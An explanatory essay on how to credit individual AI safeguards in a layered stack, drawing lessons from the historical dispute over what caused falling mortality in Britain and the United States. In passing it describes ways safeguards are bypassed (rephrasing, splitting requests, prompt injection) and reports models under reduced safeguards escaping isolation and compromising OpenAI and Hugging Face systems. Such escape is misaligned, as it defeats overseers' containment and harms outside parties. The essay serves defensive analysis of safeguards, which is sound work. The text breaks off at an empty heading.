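# Telling which of many AI safeguards reduced harm: methods and lessons from the dispute over the fall in mortality

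## What it means to credit one safeguard among many

Companies that build large AI models use many safeguards at once. A safeguard is any measure meant to reduce harm from an AI system, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, or closing the accounts of people who misuse it. The safeguards that protect one deployed system form its stack. Attribution, which means assigning part of a change in an outcome to one of several causes, is difficult for a stack because developers often introduce safeguards around the same time and several may act on the same request. Since the 1950s, historians, demographers and economists have faced a similar problem in trying to determine how much of the long fall in death rates in Britain and the United States came from each of better living standards, sanitation and medicine.

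Suppose that within a few months an AI developer trains its model to refuse more requests, adds a classifier (a program that sorts text into harmful and harmless) and tightens its account rules. Reports of serious misuse then fall, or none ever come in. The developer must decide which safeguards to keep, strengthen or drop, but a low count of incidents is consistent with almost any choice.

Keeping every safeguard has drawbacks. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes several. A classifier made by prompting a language model uses computing power and adds delay for every input it checks. Refusal training can make a model refuse ordinary medical questions. Filtering out all research on pathogens would also remove what a model needs to help with vaccines. A company that credits the wrong safeguard may keep it,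 along with its drawbacks, and drop the one that was preventing harm.

### The safeguards and where they act

The Frontier Model Forum sorts safeguards into five families: measures that limit what a model is able to do, measures that shape how it behaves, measures that detect and interrupt misuse, controls on access, and help for outsiders who defend against AI-enabled threats. On the path from a request to a harm, the main kinds act at these points:

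| Safeguard | Point on the path | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data filtering | Before any request, during training | Keeps a model from learning, for example, how to make a weapon |
| Access control | Before a request reaches the model | Limits who may use a model or a particular ability, by identity checks and tiers of access |
| Input classifier | On the request | Flags or blocks a harmful request |
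| Refusal training | As the model responds | Makes the model likely to decline |
| Output classifier | On the answer, before the user sees it | Stops or alters a harmful answer |
| Sandboxing and permissions | As the model acts through tools | Restricts its use of networks, files and other software |
| Monitoring | During or after the exchange, often across many exchanges | Finds misuse that no single message reveals |
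| Account enforcement | After detection, on the user's later requests | Slows, suspends or ends access |
| Help for outside defenders | After an answer has left the system | Supports, for example, the screening of orders for synthetic DNA |

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to warn a user it suspects of a violation, or to throttle, limit, suspend or terminate that user's access. A suspended user can still act on answers received earlier, so enforcement mostly affects future use.

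The number of safeguards in a stack depends on how one counts them. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, maps five practices, including testing models before release, which prevents harm only through the decisions it informs. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research written for governments, lists seventeen technical safeguards. The count affects how credit is divided. Someone who treats "monitoring" as a single safeguard will give it one share of the credit, while someone who splits it into user monitoring, content filters and checks on a model's written reasoning will have three shares to give out for the same work.

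Most of the safeguards a developer controls act early in the process of misuse. GovAI's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* divides misuse into three stages, the first of which is a malicious actor gaining access to the capabilities needed to cause harm. Blocking an image generator from producing pornographic deepfakes of real people is an intervention at that stage. Anyone who gets past it still has to carry out the plan and may fail for reasons unrelated to AI, so a blocked answer is weaker evidence of prevented harm than it looks.

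Developers layer safeguards because each one can fail, and what passes one may be stopped by another. Security engineers call this defence in depth. Knowledge filtered out of a model's training data returns if a user pastes it into the conversation or retrains the model on it. A model trained to refuse a direct request may comply when someone rephrases it. Prompted classifiers can miss a harmful project that a user has split into innocent-looking steps or spread over several accounts. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) compares layered safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up all the way through. For models released up to July 2025, it reports that attackers given ten attempts could succeed about half the time with prompt injection, which means feeding a model inputs designed to get round its safeguards. It also cites research in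 which attackers defeated several layers by designing an attack against each.

The practice now covers a model's whole life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the company's use of sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use a model internally, and protections against misuse and misalignment after public release.

Developers also set the strength of one layer with the others in mind. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a model with stronger behavioural training may need fewer restrictions on access. This is sensible engineering, but it makes it harder to compare companies later. If one company has loose access rules because its refusal training is good, and another has strict rules because its refusal training is poor, the company with strict rules may well have more incidents. Someone who compared only their access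 rules and incidents would wrongly conclude that strict rules do harm.

### What "effect" can mean

To say that a safeguard reduced harm is to compare what happened with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the safeguard, with everything else free to respond. Without an output classifier, a company might have trained its model to refuse more, and its human reviewers might have caught more. Some would-be attackers would have noticed the gap, and attacks would have increased. A counterfactual that removes the classifier but holds everyone else's behavior fixed is often the easiest to compute, but it is highly unrealistic.

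Adding a safeguard and removing it can lead to opposite conclusions about whether it prevents harm. A safeguard's addition effect is the harm it prevents when a developer introduces it with no other safeguard in place. Its removal effect is the rise in harm when the developer takes it out of the full set. Suppose refusal training and an output classifier would each stop the same harmful request. Either one prevents the harm when introduced alone, but removing one while the other remains changes nothing, so each has an addition effect and a removal effect of zero. The two effects differ because the safeguards interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on whether the other is present.

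Published measurements are often closer to one of these effects than their headlines suggest. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training text and trained models from scratch on what was left. The filtering cut the models' accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by a third, measured relative to random guessing. This resembles an addition effect, since the test measured what the filtering did without classifiers or account bans. But because the outcome was test accuracy, the one-third figure doesn't show how much harm the filtering would prevent in a product that already has a full stack of safeguards.

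In statistics, an estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. "The effect of the classifier" is too vague to be one. A precise estimand would compare the number of cyberattacks people carry out each month with this model's help while the output classifier is running with the number they would carry out if the company switched it off and left the other safeguards in place. Using a model with no safeguards as the baseline would give a different estimand. To define an estimand, researchers must choose an outcome, population, period and comparison, and many disagreements about credit are about one of these choices.

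Some decisions can be made without dividing credit among safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, release depends on whether the residual risk (what remains once the safeguards are in place) stays within acceptable levels. The Frontier Model Forum describes models that compare a whole set of safeguards with an unmitigated baseline. A company can be right that its safeguards are sufficient without knowing which ones make them so, but not knowing becomes a problem when it wants to change them.

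### Three questions about credit

People who argue about whether a safeguard "works" are often answering different questions.

How much a measure contributed to a past fall in deaths depends on how strong its effect was and on how widely and how early people adopted it. A measure can therefore save lives and still explain very little of a large fall, as research on American tuberculosis shows. Tuberculosis killed 194 of every 100,000 Americans in 1900 and 71 in 1930. The economists Anderson, Charles and Rees, who review their research in *Public Health Efforts and the US Mortality Transition*, used records of deaths from tuberculosis of the lungs in more than 500 municipalities between 1900 and 1917. They found that opening a state-run sanatorium, where patients lived apart from the public, reduced such deaths by almost 4 percent. They also calculated that the country's death rate would have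 been close to the actual one if nobody had adopted any of the anti-tuberculosis movement's measures.

The credit a safeguard deserves for reducing harm in the past is a poor guide to what would happen if a developer removed it today, because conditions have changed. Vaccination deserves enormous credit for eradicating smallpox, yet the disease did not return when countries then stopped vaccinating the general public. Conversely, a safeguard that prevented almost no harm when models were weak may be indispensable now that they can do more damage, and you could not tell that from its past record.

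*What would the next safeguard add?* The baseline for this question is the existing stack of safeguards, including their overlaps, so the useful evidence comes from cases that all of them missed. In June 2026 Anthropic began using self-assessment, in which its Claude model gives a short safety judgement on each conversation after responding. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Those numbers measure agreement with another detector. A layer that agreed perfectly with the stronger classifier would find nothing that classifier could not, though it might cost less to run. Better evidence of what self-assessment added is that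 it exposed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. Finding misuse does not by itself prevent harm, however, and how much harm followed from the undetected activity would have to be estimated separately.

### The fall in mortality

Around 1850, roughly 22 of every 1,000 people in England and Wales died each year. By 1901 the figure was about 17, and by 1971 it was about 5, after adjustment for the ageing of the population. National records start later in the United States. The rate was about 17 per 1,000 in 1900 in the states that registered deaths, and about 11 for the whole country in 1940. Over those forty years American life expectancy at birth rose from about 47 years to about 63. Mortality changed most in cities, which were far deadlier than the countryside in the mid-nineteenth century. Anderson, Charles and Rees note that this difference had almost disappeared by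 the 1940s.

Most of the fall in mortality in both countries came from a decline in deaths from infectious disease. Tuberculosis, typhoid, cholera, scarlet fever, measles, diarrhoea and pneumonia killed people of all ages, especially children. Thomas McKeown, a British physician and historian of medicine, estimated that the decline in deaths from infections accounts for about three quarters of the fall in England and Wales between the mid-nineteenth century and 1971. To explain the fall in mortality, we have to explain why fewer people caught these diseases or why fewer of those who caught them died.

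The fall in mortality has three main candidate explanations. McKeown credited rising living standards, above all better food, which helped people survive infection. A second school of historians and economists mainly credits sanitation and other public health work, such as clean water, sewers and safe milk, which kept microbes away from people. The case for medicine rests on vaccines, antitoxins and, from the 1930s, drugs that cured infections.

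The causes of the fall in mortality overlapped in time, much as AI safeguards do. Anderson, Charles and Rees point out that American cities often introduced several health measures within a few years, which made it hard for researchers to isolate the effect of any one. Incomes and diets were changing over the same decades. Registration of deaths was incomplete, doctors named causes of death by the knowledge of their day, and there was little evidence of what ordinary people ate. Which cause gets the credit also matters for policy, because a government that credits food and wages will spend differently from one that credits waterworks or clinics. These stakes have led scholars to attack one another's methods for seventy years, and the faults they found are on record for anyone who has to judge many AI safeguards from a decline in overall harm.

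The AI case differs in two respects. The first is that attackers adapt on purpose, whereas nobody was directing the evolution of cholera to get past water filters. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes sophisticated and persistent actors who continuously test the company's safeguards and try to get round them. A safeguard's measured effect therefore reflects the period in which it was measured and may shrink as attackers learn. A fall in misuse on one system may also be displacement, in which harmful activity moves to another system or method after one route closes. Someone counting incidents at a single company would record that as success.

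The other difference helps AI researchers, because a developer can sometimes switch a safeguard off and run the same requests again, whereas no city could dig up its sewers for a year to see how many people died. The Frontier Model Forum mentions giving safety researchers a version of a model with reduced refusal training so that they can assess its risks more fully. A company can disconnect a classifier in moments, but it can't switch off data filtering in a model that has already been trained, so Chen and colleagues had to train new models to study it. Such tests can also do harm. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity evaluations in which OpenAI ran its models with reduced safeguards so that testers could see the full extent of the risk. The models got round the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure,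 along with systems belonging to Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models.

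## The case for living standards: McKeown's argument by elimination

Thomas McKeown could not test what would have happened in the nineteenth century without better food or clean water, so he worked from records. He used the causes of death registered in England and Wales from the late 1830s, and the dates when treatments and sanitary works were introduced. He considered each possible cause of the fall in mortality, rejected most of them and credited better nutrition with the decline that remained unexplained. This is an argument by elimination, which credits a cause because the arguer has ruled out the alternatives considered.

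McKeown developed the argument in papers from 1955 onwards. In *The role of medicine* (McKeown, 1976), he used it to question the belief that health depends on understanding the body and its diseases as mechanisms, a belief he thought most medical work rested on. That book and its companion, *The Modern Rise of Population*, were widely read. *The McKeown thesis* (Colgrove, 2002) recounts that people in Britain and the United States had by then begun to doubt the value of expensive medical technology.

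### Which diseases declined

McKeown first calculated how much each cause of death contributed to the fall in mortality. For each cause, he subtracted the later death rate from the earlier one and divided the result by the fall in the death rate from all causes. If the total rate falls from 20 to 10 per 1,000 and the rate for tuberculosis falls from 3 to 1, tuberculosis accounts for 20 percent of the fall. Using this method, McKeown estimated that infections account for about three quarters of the fall. *The Contribution of Medical Care to Mortality Decline* (Mackenbach, 1996) reports the exact figure as 74 percent for 1848–54 to 1971.

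McKeown then grouped the infections by how they spread. *Mortality Decline by Cause in Urban and Rural England and Wales, 1851-1910* (Hinde and Harris, 2019) gives his shares up to 1901. There are two versions for 1901 to 1971. One comes from a 1975 paper by McKeown, Record and Turner, summarised in AcaWiki's *An Interpretation of the Decline of Mortality in England and Wales*. The other comes from *Improving Population Health in Industrialised Nations* (Sussex and Yuen, 2000), which took it from the data in McKeown's books.

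| Share of the total fall in mortality | 1848–54 to 1901 | 1901 to 1971 (1975 paper) | 1901 to 1971 (book data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airborne infections, such as tuberculosis and pneumonia | 44% | 45% | 39% |
| Water- and food-borne infections, such as cholera and diarrhoea | 33% | 16% | 16% |
| Other infections | 15% | about a tenth | 12% |
| Causes other than infection | 8% | about a quarter | 33% |

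The shares are less exact than they look. The two versions for 1901 to 1971 differ by six percentage points on airborne infections, although both come from McKeown's work. Some categories are also vague. In Sussex and Yuen's breakdown, deaths that doctors attributed to convulsions or teething make up half of the "other infections" share.

Mackenbach repeated the calculation for the Netherlands between the late 1870s and 1970. Named infections accounted for only about 46 percent of the fall in mortality. He thought the true share was much closer to McKeown's figure, partly because Dutch doctors had recorded many feverish children as dying of convulsions, which the Dutch tables count as a nervous disease.

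These shares show which diseases people stopped dying of. To say why, McKeown had to connect each group of diseases with a cause.

### Ruling out medicine, weaker germs and sanitation

McKeown first considered medicine, comparing the date of the first effective treatment for each infection with the course of deaths from it. According to Mackenbach, for most infections McKeown chose the arrival of sulfonamides and antibiotics in the 1930s and 1940s. He used earlier dates for a few diseases, such as diphtheria, for which antitoxin arrived in the late nineteenth century, and syphilis, for which Salvarsan arrived in the early twentieth. Most vaccines other than the one for smallpox came into use in the 1940s and 1950s, when most of the decline was already over. Doctor Skeptic (2013), a blogger who reviewed the book, notes that McKeown credited treatment with exactly 3.2 percent of the fall in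 tuberculosis deaths between 1848 and 1971, and doubts that anyone could know the figure so precisely. The general chronology is better supported. In the Netherlands, only 4 to 5 percent of the fall in deaths from infection came after 1950.

A disease can also kill fewer people because the microbe becomes less dangerous. McKeown accepted this explanation for scarlet fever and a few other diseases that streptococcus bacteria cause. He judged that most other infections had not changed in character, so he rejected it as a general explanation.

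McKeown had two arguments against sanitation as the main cause of the fall in mortality. Sewers and clean water protect people from microbes they swallow but do little about microbes they breathe in, and airborne infections contributed most to the fall. He also argued that sanitary works took effect only from about 1880, when mortality was already well into its decline. He did credit hygiene with most of the decline in water- and food-borne infections, so on his figures sanitation could explain up to a third of the fall in mortality before 1901 and about a sixth of the fall after it.

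That left living standards, especially food. McKeown, Record and Turner reasoned that a well-fed person may catch an airborne infection as easily as a hungry one but is much more likely to survive it. They assigned the airborne group mainly to nutrition and the water- and food-borne group mainly to hygiene. Because the airborne group was the largest, they concluded that nutrition was probably the major influence on the whole decline. Mackenbach points out that McKeown gave no direct evidence for this last step, only circumstantial signs that the food supply had improved.

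### The American version

The sociologist John McKinlay and the mathematician Sonja McKinlay applied the same reasoning about dates to the United States in *The Questionable Contribution of Medical Measures to the Decline of Mortality* (1977). In their data, the death rate, adjusted for age and sex, fell from 17.54 per 1,000 in 1900 to 5.39 in 1973. About 92 percent of this decline came before 1950, and the steep rise in medical spending came after most of the fall.

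They chose ten infectious diseases whose decline people commonly credited to a particular drug or vaccine: tuberculosis, pneumonia, influenza, diphtheria, whooping cough, measles, scarlet fever, typhoid, smallpox and polio. Together these accounted for nearly 40 percent of the total fall in mortality. For each disease, they found the first year in which the drug or vaccine was in widespread or commercial use. They then multiplied the fraction of the disease's decline that came after that year by the disease's share of the total fall.

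Pneumonia shows how the calculation works. It accounted for 11.7 percent of the total fall, and 17.2 percent of its decline came after 1935, the year the McKinlays used to mark the arrival of treatment. The decline in pneumonia after that year therefore makes up about 2 percent of the total fall (0.117 × 0.172 ≈ 0.02). The McKinlays did the same for influenza, diphtheria, whooping cough and polio, the other diseases that declined substantially after the intervention, and reached a total of 3.5 percent. They called this a reasonable upper limit on what medical measures had contributed since 1900, because it credits medicine with all of the later decline in these five diseases. Of the five, only polio deaths visibly changed course when the medical measure arrived.

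Medical measures could have contributed more than this figure, however. It leaves out the decline in tuberculosis after effective drugs arrived, because the McKinlays considered the death rate negligible by then, but tuberculosis accounted for 16.5 percent of the total fall, more than any of the other nine diseases. The figure also includes nothing for heart disease, cancer or stroke, because the McKinlays thought no comparable measure existed against these. And if deaths would otherwise have risen, an intervention could have achieved more than the decline that followed it. Polio deaths peaked in 1930 and again in 1950, and the McKinlays expected another peak around 1970. If they were right, the vaccine may have prevented more deaths than the fall in the death rate suggests.

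That remark about polio seems inconsistent with another part of their paper. Researchers sometimes fit a line to the death rate before a vaccine, extend it past the vaccine's introduction and treat the gap between the line and the actual death rate as the vaccine's effect. The McKinlays reject this practice because the error of a fitted line can be calculated only within the range of the points used to fit it. The warning is fair, but estimating a vaccine's effect requires some view of what would have happened without it.

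These faults affect the McKinlays' estimate more than their main conclusion. If the true figure were three times as high, medical measures would still account for only about a tenth of the fall in mortality. Colgrove, writing a quarter of a century after the dispute began, reports that most historians accept this part of McKeown's case, that medical treatment did little to reduce mortality before the mid-twentieth century.

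### Direct evidence for nutrition

Rejecting medicine as the cause doesn't establish that food was responsible. Later researchers looked for the evidence McKeown had lacked, and some of what they found is good. According to *When Did the Health Gradient Emerge* (2020), a study of social class and death in southern Sweden, malnourished people in the past were more likely to die of infections such as measles, tuberculosis, whooping cough and diarrhoea. The study also cites research showing that deaths among poorer Swedes responded strongly to food prices in the early nineteenth century. That research ties food to mortality quite directly, but it concerns sudden changes in price. People who die when bread is expensive might still gain little from a slow improvement in ordinary diets.

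Robert Fogel, an economic historian, studied changes over much longer periods, for which height is a useful measure. Children who eat too little or are often ill grow less, so the average height of adults partly reflects their diet and health in childhood. In the British data that Roderick Floud and colleagues assembled, average height rose for men born between about 1750 and 1820, fell for those born between 1820 and 1860, and then rose again. This fits fairly well with life expectancy in England, which improved little between the 1830s and the 1860s and then began to rise steadily. The height data are probably the best support for McKeown's conclusion, because they come from people's bodies and don't depend on ruling out other explanations.

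Height depends on disease as well as food, though, so we cannot tell from height alone which of the two changed. A child with repeated diarrhoea absorbs less of what it eats and uses energy fighting the infection, so clean water could make a population taller with no change in its diet. English peers could presumably afford to eat well, yet until well into the eighteenth century they lived no longer than commoners, which also suggests that good food alone was not enough to lengthen life.

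The timing of gains in living standards is also a problem for McKeown's argument. Fogel, in *The Conquest of High Mortality and Hunger in Europe and America*, concluded that the living conditions of the lower classes had a mixed record until at least the 1870s or 1880s, and that their great gains came between 1890 and 1955. McKeown had dismissed sanitation as an explanation for the start of the decline in mortality because it took effect only from about 1880. By the same test, gains that came mostly after 1890 cannot explain the start of the decline either. They fit its later course much better, since Hinde and Harris calculate that mortality improved almost as much between the 1890s and the following decade as it had over the previous forty years.

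Bernard Harris defended a more modest version of the thesis in *Public health, nutrition and the decline of mortality* (2004). He argued that nutrition was one of several factors, often interacting, that played a key role in England and Wales from about 1750 to 1914. This is easier to believe than McKeown's version, but it doesn't rank nutrition above the other factors, since a factor can be important without being the largest. That ranking made McKeown's thesis useful to people deciding where to spend money.

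### What elimination requires

McKeown noticed that his argument resembled Sherlock Holmes's method of eliminating the impossible and accepting whatever remains as the truth. Mackenbach replies that this reasoning is valid only if the list of possible causes is complete. McKeown's list was incomplete, because he said almost nothing about changes in behaviour, such as better personal hygiene and the spread of birth control. Mackenbach suggests that a broad cultural change in the Netherlands around 1850 encouraged both new businesses and healthier habits. If so, living standards and health could have improved together without living standards causing much of the improvement in health.

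A list of possible causes can also be incomplete because one of its categories is too narrow. By "sanitation" McKeown mostly meant drinking water and sewage. Mackenbach points out that sanitary reformers also worked for better ventilation in workplaces and less crowded houses, which could have reduced airborne infections. McKeown ruled out water and sewage as causes of the fall in tuberculosis, but wrote as though he had ruled out sanitary reform as a whole. His category of living standards was instead so broad that almost any improvement could count in its favour. Better housing, for example, could count whether it resulted from higher wages or from a building regulation.

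Elimination also needs the same standard of proof for every candidate. McKeown credited medicine only if an effective treatment arrived before most of the decline, and sanitation only if it could have affected the diseases in question, but he required only that nutrition be a plausible cause. He also tended to treat a lack of evidence as evidence of no effect. Mackenbach gives the example of isolating tuberculosis patients in sanatoria. Nobody had good evidence on whether it worked, and Mackenbach calls it irrational to assume that it did nothing. Anderson, Charles and Rees have since found a small positive effect in America.

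The order of elimination matters for the same reason. The last cause considered is credited with everything the others could not be shown to have done, including the effects of causes nobody thought of and of errors in the data. If McKeown had first asked for direct proof that diets had improved enough to prevent tuberculosis, he would have found little, and could have credited the same fall in deaths to housing or weaker germs. The historian Robert Woods reasoned similarly in 2000. He agreed with McKeown that tuberculosis was the most important disease in the decline, but found little evidence that diet was responsible and concluded that the infection had become less virulent. Hinde and Harris note that he had no direct evidence for that either.

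### The dispute over the death records

*‘A confession of ignorance’* (2015), a study of Scottish death records, observes that most major theories of the long fall in mortality rest on counts of deaths by disease. McKeown's argument depends on them heavily, because he inferred the cause of the fall from the diseases involved. The historian Simon Szreter re-examined this evidence in *The Importance of Social Intervention in Britain's Mortality Decline c. 1850-1914* and questioned whether McKeown's interpretation was coherent. According to Colgrove's account of the 1988 version, McKeown had confused tuberculosis with bronchitis and pneumonia, and so misdated the decline in tuberculosis and underestimated deaths from the other two diseases. Szreter concluded that McKeown had exaggerated the importance of airborne infections, and gave more of the credit for the fall to public health work by local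 government.

A change in diagnosis can look like a change in health. Suppose tuberculosis killed 100 people one year and another 100 in a year three decades later, but doctors recorded 20 of the later deaths as bronchitis. Tuberculosis would seem to have declined by a fifth although nobody had been saved. The McKinlays defended death records with a study of 9,501 deaths in 75 hospitals, which compared doctors' diagnoses with autopsies. Autopsies confirmed only 67 percent of the diagnoses of rectal cancer, but they also revealed almost exactly as many missed cases as wrong diagnoses, so the total was about right. This supports a count at one date more than it supports a trend, because the balance of errors can shift as medical fashions change.

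Moving deaths between tuberculosis and bronchitis would not change McKeown's airborne total, because both diseases belong to the airborne group. The more serious difficulty is that, by Hinde and Harris's figures, deaths from lung diseases other than tuberculosis rose between the 1850s and the 1870s and did not begin to fall until after the 1880s. If better food was making people more resistant to airborne infections in general, it is hard to see why these deaths increased while deaths from tuberculosis fell.

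Szreter's critics have answered his objections about tuberculosis. Sumit Guha argued in 1994 that nineteenth-century doctors could tell it from bronchitis, because the two diseases killed people at different ages and tuberculosis varied less with the seasons. Woods repeated McKeown's analysis with a computerised version of the official records and got a broadly similar picture. Hinde and Harris, who measured each disease by its effect on life expectancy, found that tuberculosis of the lungs declined steadily from the 1850s. This decline contributed 2.25 of the 9.05 years that life expectancy gained between the 1850s and the first decade of the twentieth century, or 25 percent. Declines in water-borne diseases and typhus together contributed 17 percent. McKeown therefore seems to have been right about the importance of tuberculosis, and Szreter's objection about the timing of its decline looks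 weaker than it did in 1988.

Hinde and Harris also found that deaths from tuberculosis of the lungs fell at almost the same rate in towns and in the countryside. Sanitary works do not easily explain this, because they were concentrated in towns. A nationwide improvement in diet would fit, but so would a weaker germ. McKeown himself accepted that a weaker germ explained the decline of scarlet fever, which contributed another 13 percent of the gain in life expectancy. Yet he counted scarlet fever among the airborne infections, the group he used to measure the influence of nutrition.

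Other errors in the records mix deaths from different groups in McKeown's classification. Until 1869 the official tables listed typhus and typhoid under one heading, although lice spread typhus and contaminated water spreads typhoid. Deaths from the two diseases together fell from 0.88 per 1,000 in the 1860s to 0.38 in the 1870s. Hinde and Harris say there is no obvious way to divide this fall between the two diseases. Anyone studying the effect of clean water therefore has to judge how much of the fall to count.

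### The dating fallacy in an AI example

The most persuasive part of McKeown's method is establishing when a measure was introduced, and AI developers could easily do the same. Suppose a company counts 100 serious harms from its model in one year. The annual count falls to 40 before the company ships an output classifier and to 10 afterwards, so 60 of the total fall of 90 came before the classifier.

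One engineer says that the classifier did a third of the work. Another says that harm was falling anyway, so the classifier was unnecessary. The record is consistent with both claims and with many others, because the classifier's effect depends on how many harms there would have been without it:

| What would have happened without the classifier | Harms in the later year without it | Harms it prevented that year |
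|---|---|---|
| The earlier improvement continues | 10 | 0 |
| Harm stays level | 40 | 30 |
| Attackers learn to get past the older safeguards | 100 | 90 |

The first engineer has assumed that harm would have stayed at 40 without the classifier. Even if that is correct, the classifier prevented 30 of the 40 remaining harms, or three quarters. That figure is more useful than "a third" for deciding whether to keep the classifier, because "a third" is only the share of the decline that happened after the classifier arrived.

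The second engineer assumes, perhaps wrongly, that whatever reduced harm from 100 to 40 would have kept working. The company's account rules may have driven away casual misusers, who had caused 60 of the harms, while the other 40 came from determined attackers whom the rules had never stopped. Without the classifier, the decline would then have ended at 40. Attackers might also have shared ways around the rules, and harm would then have risen, much as the McKinlays expected polio to return.

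The shipping date may be the wrong starting point. If the company had tried the classifier on some of its users during the previous year, some of the fall from 100 to 40 would be due to the classifier. The McKinlays also had to choose a starting date for each drug, and used the year it came into wide use instead of the year of its discovery or first clinical trial.

The share also depends on when the counting begins and ends. If the company had records from an earlier year with 200 harms, the same drop of 30 would be about 16 percent of the decline instead of a third, even though the classifier was the same. Moving the end of the period can change the share just as much. McKeown and his colleagues credited smallpox vaccination with about 5 percent of the fall in the death rate during the second half of the nineteenth century, but a reviewer in The New York Review of Books noted that his figure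 was 1.6 percent when the period ran to 1971. Neither figure includes the deaths that vaccination prevented between its introduction around 1800 and the year McKeown's count began.

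## The case for sanitation: comparing cities that acted at different times

Szreter criticized McKeown's use of the death records and offered his own explanation for the fall in mortality. He argued that economic growth made people healthier only when local government spent some of the proceeds on public health. He stressed preventive measures and local authorities' response to overcrowded towns between 1850 and 1914. Szreter (2002), in *The McKeown Thesis*, added that McKeown had neglected the redistributive politics that accompanied the public health movement from its nineteenth-century beginnings.

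Economic growth alone had a poor record of raising life expectancy. According to *Public health and English local government*, British life expectancy had been rising gradually but stalled by the 1820s, as people crowded into industrial towns with bad housing and more infectious disease. Parliament created elected town governments with the power to tax, and in 1848 it allowed them to appoint medical officers of health. Many towns built waterworks in these decades, but the historian John Hassan argues that these mainly benefited industries that needed clean, soft water. *New perspectives on the contribution of sanitary investments to mortality decline* (Aidt, Davenport and Gray, 2022) reports that spending rose substantially and kept rising after the Public Health Acts of 1866, 1872 and 1875 required towns to provide clean water and dispose of sewage, and gave them cheap loans to do it.

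This fits the timing of the improvement in English life expectancy, which became steady only after the 1860s. But a country that is getting richer can afford both more sewers and more food, so the timing of national changes cannot separate Szreter's explanation from McKeown's. Comparing towns is more useful. A council could keep local taxes low by spending very little on sanitation. *Infant mortality and social causality* (Nosrati, Kelly and Szreter, 2024) notes that infant mortality still varied greatly between industrial towns around 1900. If sanitation saved lives, deaths should have fallen sooner in the towns that built it sooner.

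### How a panel comparison works

A panel comparison follows several places over time and compares those that have adopted a measure with those that have not yet. Suppose City A and City B both had 20 deaths per 1,000 people in 1905. City A began filtering its water in 1908 and City B did not. By 1911 the death rate was 15 in City A and 18 in City B. City B's rate fell by 10 percent without filters. If City A's rate would also have fallen by 10 percent, to 18, the filters prevented 3 deaths per 1,000, or about 17 percent of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred. Someone who looked only at City A might credit the filters with the whole fall of 5 per 1,000.

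Economists usually report this comparison in log points. A log point is one hundredth of a change in the natural logarithm of the death rate. For small changes, a log point is close to one percent, but the gap widens as changes get larger. A fall of 13 log points is about 12 percent, and a fall of 43 is about 35 percent. With many cities, researchers fit a single equation to all the data. They allow each city its own normal level of mortality and subtract changes shared by all cities in the same year, such as the effect of a national epidemic.

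The calculation assumes that, without filters, City A's death rate would have changed as City B's did. If City A built its filters in response to a terrible typhoid outbreak, its death rate would probably have fallen back anyway, and researchers would mistake the recovery for an effect of the filters. City A might also have been improving faster than City B for years. Researchers can check for this by looking at the years before adoption. They can also allow each city its own straight-line trend, although this may hide part of an effect that builds up slowly.

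When a city adopts several measures within a few years, a comparison that includes only one of them may credit it with the effects of the others. Chicago, for example, set standards for its milk in 1908, opened a channel to flush sewage away from the lake in 1910 and began chlorinating its water in 1912. Cities can also affect one another. Salford invested little in waterworks because Manchester supplied its water, so a researcher who compared towns by their spending on waterworks would wrongly conclude that Salford lacked clean water.

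Comparing cities that acted at different times can't measure the effect of something every city adopts at once, because no city is left without it for comparison. Chlorination came close to this in the United States, where most large cities adopted it within about ten years of its first large-scale use in 1908. AI developers can avoid the problem by releasing a safeguard to some users before others.

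### Clean water in thirteen American cities

The most influential panel comparison in this dispute is *The Role of Public Health Improvements in Health Advances* (2004), a working paper by the economists David Cutler and Grant Miller that the journal *Demography* published in 2005. Cutler and Miller studied 13 large American cities from 1900 to 1936. They recorded when each city began filtering its water through sand, which removes most bacteria, and when it began adding chlorine. They then compared death rates before and after, adjusting for each city's age structure, sex ratio, racial composition, share of immigrants, own trend over time and mortality in the previous five years.

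Cutler and Miller argued that politics made the exact year of adoption close to random. In Philadelphia, a chemist whom the council hired in 1885 judged the water good, but other scientists disagreed. The council approved an experimental filter plant in 1892, after cholera broke out in Europe, but dropped the project when the outbreak passed. In 1898 a private scheme that included filters was close to approval when a junior councillor revealed that its backers had offered him a bribe. The city approved filtration after electing a new mayor in 1900, but most residents did not get filtered water until late in the decade. Fear of cholera did influence the council, but bribes and elections seem to have had more effect on the final date.

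Filtration on its own appeared to reduce total mortality by 16 log points and infant mortality by 43. Cutler and Miller then combined the effects of filtration and chlorination and divided them by the fall in mortality over the whole period:

| Deaths | Combined effect of filtration and chlorination (log points) | Actual fall, 1900–1936 | Share credited to clean water |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ages | 13 | 30% | 43% |
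| Infants under one | 46 | 62% | 74% |
| Children aged one to four | 50 | 81% | 62% |

They estimated that the benefits were worth 23 times the cost, even if cities had to rebuild their entire water systems every ten years.

Cutler and Miller later corrected an arithmetical mistake in these shares in *Erratum*. They had divided a change in log points by a change in percent. A fall of 46 log points is only 37 percent, and 37 divided by 62 is 59 percent, not 74. The same correction reduces the share for all ages only from 43 to 41 percent, because log points and percentages are nearly equal for small changes.

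Two checks in the paper seemed to support the result. Clean water had no detectable effect on deaths from cancer or diabetes, which it should not have affected, and deaths dropped sharply in the year filtration began. But the estimates also showed infant mortality already 18 log points lower in the five years before filtration. Cutler and Miller thought such early falls might reflect cities that introduced filtration gradually. Most of the difference instead came from errors in their data, and correcting these reduced it to 3 log points.

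### The re-analysis

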